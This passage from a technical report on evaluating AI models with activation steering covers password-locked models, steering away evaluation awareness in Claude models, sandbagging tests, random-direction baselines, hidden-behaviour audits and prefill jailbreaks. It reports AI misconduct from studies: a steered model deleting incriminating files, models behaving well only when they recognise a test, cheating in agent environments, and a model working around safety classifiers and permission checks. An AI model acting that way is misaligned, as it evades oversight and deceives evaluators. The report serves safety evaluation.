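| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

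If the MLP normally carried the signal, copying its whole activation should have transferred it. Instead, this slightly strengthened the original answer. Copying one direction within that activation had a large effect, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. An MLP of this size compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so its activations can differ along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the output. The researchers could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

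In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the disconnected part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because every earlier component at that position writes to it, so no signal can bypass the patch there. This is reassuring for most of the steering methods in this report, which edit the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method that found the trained directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard a dormant route as a real fact about the network. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they see a direction that flips at most 4.2% of its answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing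 that several components often contribute to one signal, so one can matter without flipping the answer alone. On average, the unpatched model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds would reduce that to about 6 to 1.

Wu and colleagues' strongest objection concerns the three-unit network. Everyone agrees that its third unit is a legitimate place to intervene, but they show that it also fails the test for an illusion. When they remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, which patching along a direction normally requires, gives the full 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. In both cases, the test doesn't distinguish the misleading direction from the third unit,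 even in the example meant to illustrate it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions, but they argue that it is meaningful in a transformer, where the units belong to separate components.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to measure the disputed effects without deciding what to call them. They compare the effect of each trained direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. Copying involves no training, so it shows how much of the effect the network itself produces there. Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest counteracts it, and training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts.

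In one of their examples, the researchers had Qwen2.5-0.5B complete a movie review and patched activations between positive and negative versions. Just before the output, patching along a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared, across fourteen models, when they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input. Further inside the network, at a single word, copying the whole activation produced about 10% of the effect of replacing the review, while patching along a trained direction produced 86%. Most of that excess depended on changes in attention. When the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, the trained direction's effect fell to 9%.

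Trained directions could also produce effects almost anywhere. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places across six models where copying the whole activation had no clear effect. A trained direction had a clear effect at 4,300 of them, though usually a small one. A clear effect from a trained direction is therefore very weak evidence that the model normally uses that place.

Makelov and colleagues' comparison measures the size of an effect, so it can't identify a dormant route by itself. In the three-unit network, copying the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation. In GPT-2, copying the residual-stream direction they consider faithful has a larger effect than copying the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

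Directions computed from differences of averages did much better than trained ones. On most tasks, their total effect was 0.88 times that of copying the whole activation. This suggests that grafts based on honest and locked averages are less likely to exaggerate, although Tanyel and Ayvaz tested copying activations between runs rather than steering.

Activating a dormant route undermines a capability test less than supplying the answers does. In the patching experiments, the new output depended on information copied from the other run. A fixed graft copies no such information, so it can't supply the answer to a new question. If accuracy on new questions rises to 0.9, the model had the knowledge, whichever route produced the answers. But the result may not show where the lock operates or whether the model could ever use the dormant route without the intervention.

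Activation Flow succeeded on Mistral-7B's fine-tuned lock, where the honest direction failed, but it may have opened a route that the password doesn't use. Copying whole activations from runs with the password would help test this, but only at layers before the model has computed its answer, because activations copied at later layers would contain the answer itself.

### When the score counts only a letter

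Most of the multiple-choice results use forced-choice scoring, which ignores every token except the four answer letters. Suppose an edit damages a model so badly that it gives a comma a probability of 90% and the four letters a combined 1%, with B slightly ahead. Forced-choice scoring records the answer as B, but the model would write a comma. On the circuit-broken model described earlier, most of the apparent recovery disappeared when the researchers counted only coherent answers.

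Ordinary locks don't show this discrepancy. When Le and colleagues had four locked models write their answers instead of scoring the letters, grafts still recovered 93% to 101% of the gap. Checking coherence wouldn't have helped with those models, because they wrote a letter and then repeated themselves. An evaluator should therefore measure coherence on a task where the model writes coherent text in its honest condition.

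Leaving out invalid answers can also inflate a score. If a steered model writes gibberish on 60 of 100 questions and answers 20 of the other 40 correctly, its accuracy is 50% on valid answers but only 20% overall. The lower figure better indicates how useful the model would be, though the higher one may still be evidence of knowledge if the valid answers weren't limited to easy questions.

A preference for one letter is harder to notice because every answer looks valid. In Tan and colleagues' science test, B was correct for 32 of the 100 questions and D for 20, so a model would score 0.32 by always answering B and 0.20 by always answering D, compared with an expected 0.25 from random guessing. With four labels on Mistral-7B's fine-tuned lock, 56% of the steered answers were the same letter, which makes the accuracy of 0.31 even less impressive. The researchers also report balanced accuracy,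 which is calculated separately for each correct letter and then averaged, so a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 0.25. Shuffling the options is another good check, because a model that knows the answer should choose it under its new letter.

Running code avoids most of these problems because a program has to pass its tests. An evaluator should still check how the edit affects the honest model. On one locked copy of StarCoder2-7B, a programming model, a graft recovered 82% of the gap but also damaged some of the hidden skill, lowering the score with the password by 12 percentage points.

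Most of these controls cost little once an evaluator has a steered model, except for training a second model on filtered data.

| Artifact | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Return to chance | Accuracy rises from below chance and stops near 25% | Calculate the chance floor and report recovery above chance |
| Letter preference | One letter dominates, and accuracy is high only where it is correct | Use balanced accuracy and shuffle the options |
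| Supplied answers | Labelled questions improve much more than new ones | Use one vector for all questions, test on held-out questions, and compare the bits in the labels with the gain |
| Taught knowledge or method | A model without the knowledge improves too | Repeat the procedure on a model trained on filtered data |
| Choosing the best run | The gain shrinks on questions not used to choose the vector, layer or strength | Choose on one set of questions and test on another |
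| Dormant pathway | A trained direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation | Compare the two, remove the disconnected part, and try a difference of averages |
| Lenient scoring | The right letter comes with incoherent text or many invalid answers | Let the model write its answer, score coherence, and count invalid answers as wrong |
| Damage to the model | The score in the honest condition falls | Apply the same edit in the honest condition |

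## Testing dispositions by changing internal features

Most controls for capability tests rely on an answer key, which disposition tests lack. In a disposition test, how much a steered result reveals about the unaltered model depends mainly on which internal feature the evaluator changed.

### Adding a trait or removing an inhibitor

An evaluator who suspects that a model is deceptive can add the trait by amplifying a direction for deception or malice. Alternatively, the evaluator can weaken whatever might be suppressing the trait. The most common candidate is evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, weakening that recognition should make it behave as it would in ordinary use.

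Adding the trait that an evaluator is trying to measure reveals little, because it can make harmless models show the trait too. Suppose that amplifying a direction for deception makes 95% of deceptive models lie, but also 90% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 5% to only 5.3%. Now suppose that weakening evaluation awareness makes 60% of deceptive models lie and 5% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 12, and a positive result raises the probability from 5% to 39%. A test that misses more deceptive models can therefore still be the better one. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

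Measuring the dose could make the first kind of test more useful. If a suspect model starts lying at a much lower dose than similar models, that is some evidence against it, just as a low PD20 is evidence of asthma. But the evaluator would need a reference range from models known to be honest, and would have to build the directions the same way for each model.

Amplifying a trait may also change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models towards and away from risk. They gave the models two questionnaires and two gambling games, one with cards and one with balloons. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Directions built from descriptions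 of risk-taking or personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not change play in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game.

Directions built from a model's own choices in a game, by contrast, changed its play in all 16 combinations but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. Only 7% of their effect carried over to the other game. Directions built from instructions to take risks affected both play and questionnaire answers, but only 32% of their effect on play remained once the researchers removed incidental cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. By combining directions, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it played recklessly. An evaluator who amplifies malice and then asks the model about its intentions may therefore learn nothing about how it would act.

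### A model trained to behave differently under test

To find out whether weakening evaluation awareness works, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, built one around a harmless habit. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers wanted a model that wrote more of them under test than in deployment, and they trained it in two steps:

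1. They continued the model's pretraining on documents about the model itself. The documents described it as using type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and as recognising that a certain cue always means a test.
2. They used expert iteration, which means sampling many answers, keeping those that show the desired behaviour and training on them. Here the desired behaviour was writing type hints in evaluation settings.

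They designed these steps to imitate how such behaviour might arise naturally. The trained model wrote more type hints when the context suggested an evaluation. Adding a steering vector then suppressed its evaluation awareness, and the model acted as though it were deployed even when the evaluation cue was present.

The researchers computed the vector from the original model, before either step of training. The trained model's runs under test would have differed from its other runs in coding style as well as in recognition of the test. A vector computed from those runs might therefore have contained the habit of writing type hints, and subtracting it could have removed type hints directly. The original model had not yet learned to associate tests with type hints, so its vector was much less likely to contain that association.

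This is a good positive control because the researchers knew how the model behaved in deployment, and steering restored that behavior. It does not measure the false-positive rate. That would require steering a model that behaves the same in tests and deployment, and checking that its behavior doesn't change. The method also relies on later training reusing the original model's representation of tests. This probably happens when the training documents explicitly state the connection, but a model that learned to recognize tests another way might represent them differently.

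### Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed results on a commercial model are in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025. Anthropic wrote scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an audit. As the model responded, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to evaluation awareness from its activations. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Each of four others was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

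| Test | Unsteered answers that mention testing | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, highest rate with steering | Misaligned, the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 opportunities to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every vector made the model mention testing less often in the first set of scenarios, but with most vectors the rate of misaligned actions rose to only 1–5% or did not rise. Anthropic also subtracted ten randomly chosen features, which reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is evidence that the increase in misaligned actions was not caused just by disturbing the model.

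The random features had the same length as the chosen features, but the vectors from prompt pairs varied in length. The random features are therefore a weaker control for those vectors, some of which may have changed the model's activations by a larger amount.

One transcript shows how difficult a steered response can be to interpret. The model played a company assistant that had been sharing the company's techniques with students. During an upcoming maintenance window, it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When Anthropic steered it towards a representation of an ordinary conversation, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led the model to take every available action without considering the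 ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. Under either explanation, the deletion would not reveal a hidden wish to destroy evidence.

Anthropic also steered a version of the model from partway through training. This version mentioned testing less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly more when unsteered. Steering raised its rate of misaligned actions further than it did in the final model, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement in behaviour over training, but that the model also improved for other reasons.

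Anthropic also tested the same earlier version without steering. It sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios and measured how active the evaluation-awareness features were. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. The correlation is weak, but it suggests that the features have some connection with behaviour even when nobody is altering them.

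The vectors may still contain something besides evaluation awareness. If a vector combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its prompt pairs do not refer to good or bad behaviour. But *fictional* and *real* may have ethical associations for a model anyway.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers tried nine ways of building such vectors on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Of the four they copied from Anthropic's system cards, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A vector of their own could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. If only awareness restrained the model, lowering it should have increased harm.

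An evaluator could check for such a mixture by applying the same vector to prompts that the model does not treat as tests. Suppose steering raises misbehaviour from 0% to 8% on obvious tests and from 1% to 2% on realistic prompts. This is consistent with the vector removing an inhibitor that was active mainly in the tests. If the rate on realistic prompts instead rises from 1% to 9%, the vector is probably removing something else or damaging the model.

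### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training process that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, then repeated the steering tests with somewhat different vectors. Some of these vectors came from prompts that Hua and colleagues had written. Anthropic set the steering strength at a quarter of the average activation length, about the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible.

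The effects were smaller in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, and harder to distinguish from those of the random controls. In automated audits, where another model invents scenarios and questions Claude over many turns, weakening evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, and random features increased it less. In a blackmail scenario, a few of the chosen vectors slightly increased misaligned actions while random features did not, and two other tests of this kind showed no change. On tests of deception and flattery, some vectors worsened the model's behaviour and others improved it, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's.

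The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Anthropic sees two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than its test results suggest, or asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second is right, steering removes a safeguard that would still work in deployment. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to test which explanation is right.

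Mowshowitz also notes that steering made Opus 4.6 mention testing less but had less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. This weakens any negative result, because that awareness may still have been suppressing the behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this concern with a model trained to behave differently when tested. Steering the model's representation of its situation changed its behaviour without a proportional change in how often it mentioned testing. Evaluators should therefore use a measurement independent of the steering vector to confirm that the model's internal recognition of the test has fallen, rather than rely on what the model writes.

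In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, described a different approach. An automated investigator read the model's internal states with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. Anthropic reports no steering in that part of the assessment.

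The descriptions suggest that evaluation awareness does not always inhibit bad behaviour. In some transcripts, an early version of the model internally treated the situation as a test, never mentioned this and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, or complied with a request that it interpreted as a test of whether it would refuse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, an earlier study that steered open-weight models towards and away from test awareness, also suggests that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if the consequences do not seem real. Weakening awareness could therefore improve behaviour on some prompts and worsen it on others, and an average change near zero could hide both effects.

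In the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigator linked internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether this recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% cannot be compared with the 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5, because it counts how often awareness influenced a choice, not how often the choice was bad.

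A simple prompting experiment suggests that the effect may now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an opportunity to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of attempts in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. These results are tentative and come from one environment, tested over a couple of days. Still, they show directly that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can restrain it, and this finding doesn't depend on interpreting a steering vector.

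### Recognising a test and acting on it

A direction in a model's activations can track whether the model recognises a test without controlling how it responds. Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, and these classifiers also identified current safety evaluations as tests. A classifier like this can rely on any difference that correlates with testing, but steering has to change something that influences behaviour.

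In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sandbag. A direction for evaluation awareness distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in new wording with an AUROC of about 0.81. But steering along it, at the layer where it carried over best to new wording, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points between the lowest and highest steering strengths, no better than steering along 24 random directions. At a later layer, steering changed accuracy by 11 points, but in the wrong direction and no more than random steering did.

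The direction therefore detected testing but not sandbagging, at least at these steering strengths. These strengths left the model's output on harmless prompts almost unchanged, so stronger steering might have worked. A model that is following a prompt to underperform may also not need to use its internal representation of being tested.

Anthropic's test for sandbagging in Opus 4.5 also found no evidence of it. Anthropic weakened directions for evaluation awareness and for refusal while the model answered questions about laboratory protocols and DNA cloning, and neither change had a significant effect on accuracy. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiments on locked models showed that a direction from one kind of withholding can have no effect on another. Opus 4.5 could therefore have been withholding knowledge through a signal that weakening these directions did not affect.

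### How often random directions cause harm

Steering a model in a random direction can produce alarming behaviour too. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that random steering raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

Over 1,000 random directions and 100 requests, the average rate of unsafe answers was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The disturbance left the models' general abilities largely intact, since Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1% at the strength used. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish did not raise these rates.

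Amplifying sparse autoencoder features produced harmful answers about as often as adding random directions, with an average rate of 4.6% on Llama. Among the most effective features were ones labelled "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". If an evaluator amplifies a feature labelled "malice" and gets harmful answers to 4 of 100 requests, the label therefore doesn't help explain the result. A single harmful answer is even weaker evidence, because 817 of the 1,000 features produced at least one.

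In one comparison under identical conditions, steering with features produced compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than steering with random directions. Evaluators who steer with a chosen feature should therefore compare it with other features from the same dictionary, as Anthropic did, and not only with random directions.

These rates do not carry over to other tests. Anthropic's ten random features produced no misaligned actions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that test measured misbehavior as an agent rather than compliance with a user's request. Relative to activation length, Korznikov and colleagues also steered two to three times as hard as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5. Even within Llama, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 13% across categories of request. Control runs therefore need the same model, prompts, layer and strength as the main test.

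### How many responses a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator uses a vector to weaken a model's evaluation awareness and gets 8 misaligned responses out of 100. Steering with random vectors of equal strength produces 3 out of 100. The difference is not reliable, even though the first rate is nearly three times the second.

If the choice of vector made no difference, each of the 11 misaligned responses would be about equally likely to fall in either group. Under that assumption, Fisher's exact test gives a 21% chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3. The estimated difference between the groups' rates of misaligned responses is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +11.

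To plan a test that would settle the matter, the evaluator can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n ≈ [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of responses in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, and p̄ is their average. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.08 and p₂ = 0.03, n is about 325, or about 365 with a correction that suits Fisher's test better. For a 90% chance of detection, n is about 435 before the correction. If the true rates were 4% and 3%, n would be about 5,300, so steering tests of ordinary size cannot detect small effects.

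These numbers hold only if the responses are independent, which usually requires a separate scenario for each. For example, ten responses to each of 33 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same scenario, carry about as much information as 330 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 89, independent responses. Writing more scenarios is therefore better than sampling the same ones again, although it takes more work.

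Trying several vectors also makes it more likely that one will produce many misaligned responses by chance. If a vector's true rate of misaligned responses is 3%, it has about a 1% chance of producing 8 or more out of 100. An evaluator who tries 20 such vectors has about a 19% chance of getting that result from at least one. As with capability tests, the evaluator should choose the vector on one set of scenarios and measure its effect on another.

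Random directions also differ from one another, so the control group needs enough of them. A vector no different in kind from ten random ones would still have a 1 in 11 chance of beating them all. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 takes at least 19 random directions.

By these standards, Anthropic's highest rate for Sonnet 4.5 is fairly strong evidence that steering had an effect. A difference between 8 in 100 and 0 in 100 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although this calculation doesn't account for choosing the best of several vectors. The evidence that the effect was specific to evaluation awareness is weaker, because Anthropic used only ten random features for comparison.

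### Steering as an aid to auditors

Steering could still be useful if it helped auditors work out what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained further not to confess to it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent always had ordinary chat access and, in most conditions, one extra tool.

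With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When it could also see how the target model answered while steered towards honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3%. The best tool, which did not change activations, had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Honesty steering hindered the agent because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed, investigated the false confessions, and spent less effort on questions that might have worked. Steering a model towards confession can make it confess whether or not it has anything to confess, which is another form of the problem with adding a trait.

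Other steering vectors did better. Sheshadri and colleagues built one from the difference between openings that tend to lead into a confession and ordinary openings, and the agent performed better with it than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But on models trained more effectively against confessing, tools that read or altered the model's internals lowered the agent's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. These tools may therefore help auditors least with models that conceal their behaviour well.

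Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use relevant evidence its tools had surfaced, and they expect this may happen less as agents improve. The steering tool showed the agent only a normal answer and a steered one. Adding an answer steered along a random feature would let the agent see which differences any steering might cause, and could prevent some of the false leads.

The strongest argument for steering dispositions is therefore that it can generate hypotheses. An auditor reading a steered transcript may notice a specific behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, and a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. In multi-turn audits of Sonnet 4.5, for example, weakening evaluation awareness made the model passively comply with harmful instructions more often, but did not make it pursue harmful goals unprompted. An auditor could predict from this that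 the unsteered model will comply more often when harmful instructions appear in a convincing workplace setting than in an obvious test.

The auditor then has to check the prediction without steering, which is difficult because the model may recognise the new scenario as a test too. If it does, its good behaviour does not refute the hypothesis. Records of real use avoid this problem if the developer has them and looks for the right thing. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks disabled. A test with a few hundred scenarios would probably miss behaviour that rare, but an auditor could use a hypothesis from steering to decide which records to search first.

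## What a result shows about the unmodified model

Records of real use can show whether a model behaves the same way without steering, but outside evaluators rarely have them, so they have to infer what the unsteered model could do from the steered result. If users can only type to the model, evaluators need to know whether any prompt would have the same effect as the steering vector.

### Why no prompt gives exactly the same activations

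*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model in an internal state that no prompt can produce. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so prompts can reach only finitely many points in activation space, which is continuous. Steering moves the activation off one of these points, and it would land on another only by a remarkable coincidence.

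The proof has to rule out the possibility that the network's structure makes such coincidences common:

1. Take two prompts, s and s′, and measure the squared distance between the steered activation on s and the ordinary activation on s′:

   g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − (F(s; Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

The function g depends on the model's weights and is zero exactly when prompt s′ reproduces the steered activation for prompt s. The steering vector v also depends on the weights, because it is a difference between the model's own average activations. A transformer built from smooth functions is real-analytic in its weights, which means that a power series gives its activations exactly near any setting of the weights. Sums and differences of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so g is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a polynomial in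 one variable has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, so if a developer draws the starting weights at random, the chance of a match between s and s′ is zero. The chance of a match between any pair of prompts is also zero, because there are only countably many pairs, and countably many sets with no volume have no volume in total.

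Trained weights are not random, but Mishra and colleagues rely on an earlier result that a finite number of training steps preserves the property. They also consider a vector designed to make the two sets of activations match at one token. The activations then almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem covers adding a vector at every token position. A reference graft instead sets a coordinate, but similar reasoning probably applies because a matching prompt would have to produce exactly the honest average.

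### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is about exact equality, so it also applies to changes that barely affect the model's output. In exact arithmetic, adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would give the model activations that no prompt can produce, yet the model would almost always write the same text. (On a real computer, rounding would usually erase the vector.) Two different prompts also almost never produce identical activations, even if one only rewords the other, but evaluators still treat the model's answer to one as evidence about how it would answer the other.

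An evaluator needs to know whether a prompt can produce activations close enough to the amplified ones to have the same effect on the output. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches and the effects of limited numerical precision to future work, though they found a similar gap in a model compressed to 4 bits.

Their experiments give some evidence about near matches. They steered three models of about a billion parameters or fewer away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona. An algorithm then tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find a prompt that produced the same activations. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered ones it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.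 The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it would have missed a longer jailbreak.

One experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. With 32 or 64 examples, a Llama model refused less often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, the model copied out a steered answer word for word when told to, again with different activations. The same text can therefore come from different internal states, so the theorem does not rule out that a user could find a prompt that produces the same output an evaluator gets by steering.

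A very simple attack often did. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". The table shows how often four of the seven models complied:

| Model | No attack | Answer begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

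Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its activations. The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so the compliance rates overstate how much the models actually helped. The attack also requires an interface that lets users write the start of the model's answer.

Six of the seven models were easy to jailbreak. On the seventh, steering worked but the prompt attack failed completely, although a better prompt might have succeeded. An evaluator who saw only the steering results would have considered all seven easy to jailbreak.

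### From a prompt to a vector

Prompting resembles steering in that the effect of an added prompt can always be written as a change to the activations of later tokens, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out. This change may differ from token to token, however, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out when shifting one existing token can stand in for adding a new one. They consider a single attention head, whose output is a weighted average of the values of earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a prompt has weight 2 and value 3, and the tokens before it have a total weight of 6 and an average value of 1. Adding a token with weight 2 and value 8 gives an output of

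(6 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 8) / 10 = 2.8

An evaluator could get the same output without the extra token by shifting the last token until it has weight 4 and value 5.5:

(6 × 1 + 4 × 5.5) / 10 = 2.8

Zhu and Zhu prove that such a shift exists if some change to the token's activation would alter the attention it receives but not its value. But they hold the rest of the context fixed and construct the shift for one later token. The same shift also works for other tokens that attend to the context similarly enough, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the difference. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match generally got worse with longer prompts or more steered tokens. They do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model generating text freely.

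This is compatible with the theorem, because one head can give the same output in two different internal states. It also doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, because many vectors could still have no equivalent prompt even if every prompt had a roughly equivalent vector.

The same study suggests a useful check, though. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, and then stopped steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability. If a withheld capability still appears after such brief steering, the model has produced most of the answer through its ordinary processing, much as it would after a prompt. If the capability appears only under continuous steering, I would be more inclined to suspect that the vector is shaping the output directly. The five tasks concerned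 safety, tone and format, so researchers would first have to try the check on locked models.

### Do the same models give way to both?

Even if a vector and a prompt work through different internal states, they may succeed on the same models. Che and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. For each of the eight unlearning methods, they saved a model at eight stages of training, and they added one public model. They attacked all 65 models in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts, two disturbed the embeddings or activations, and four altered the weights. Each attack had to use the same change for every question, so it could not force the right answer to each one.

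A table of 65 models by 11 attacks recorded how much each attack raised each model's score on hazardous biology. In a principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses of similar size, three patterns would have accounted for less than half. An evaluator who knows how well a few of these attacks work on a model can therefore make a good guess about the others.

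However, the 89% is less impressive than it sounds. The prompt attacks' success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the 11 columns contained much the same information. The models were also successive stages of a few training runs on one original model, so they were far from independent.

Fine-tuning and changes to activations were useful in different ways. The attacks on activations and embeddings succeeded more on models where the prompt attacks also succeeded, so they can help an evaluator judge which models are more vulnerable to prompts. But Che and colleagues do not present the attacks' scores as an upper limit on what prompts can achieve. They also trained the activation attack as a disturbance at layer 5, using 64 biology questions, so it is more like Activation Flow than like steering along a difference of averages or a labelled feature. They did not test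 either kind of steering.

The cautious estimates came from fine-tuning, where the better of two attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. But such an estimate can greatly overstate what someone could achieve with prompts alone. On the best models from the eight unlearning methods, the strongest prompt attacks scored 0.27 to 0.39, while the strongest attacks on weights or activations scored 0.36 to 0.71.

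To imitate an unforeseen attack, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute used a prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and only those for pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text remained clear. Both methods alter the weights, so there is little evidence that activation attacks can predict how well an unfamiliar prompt attack will work. Success on the original biology test was also a poor predictor of performance on a different biology test from the institute.

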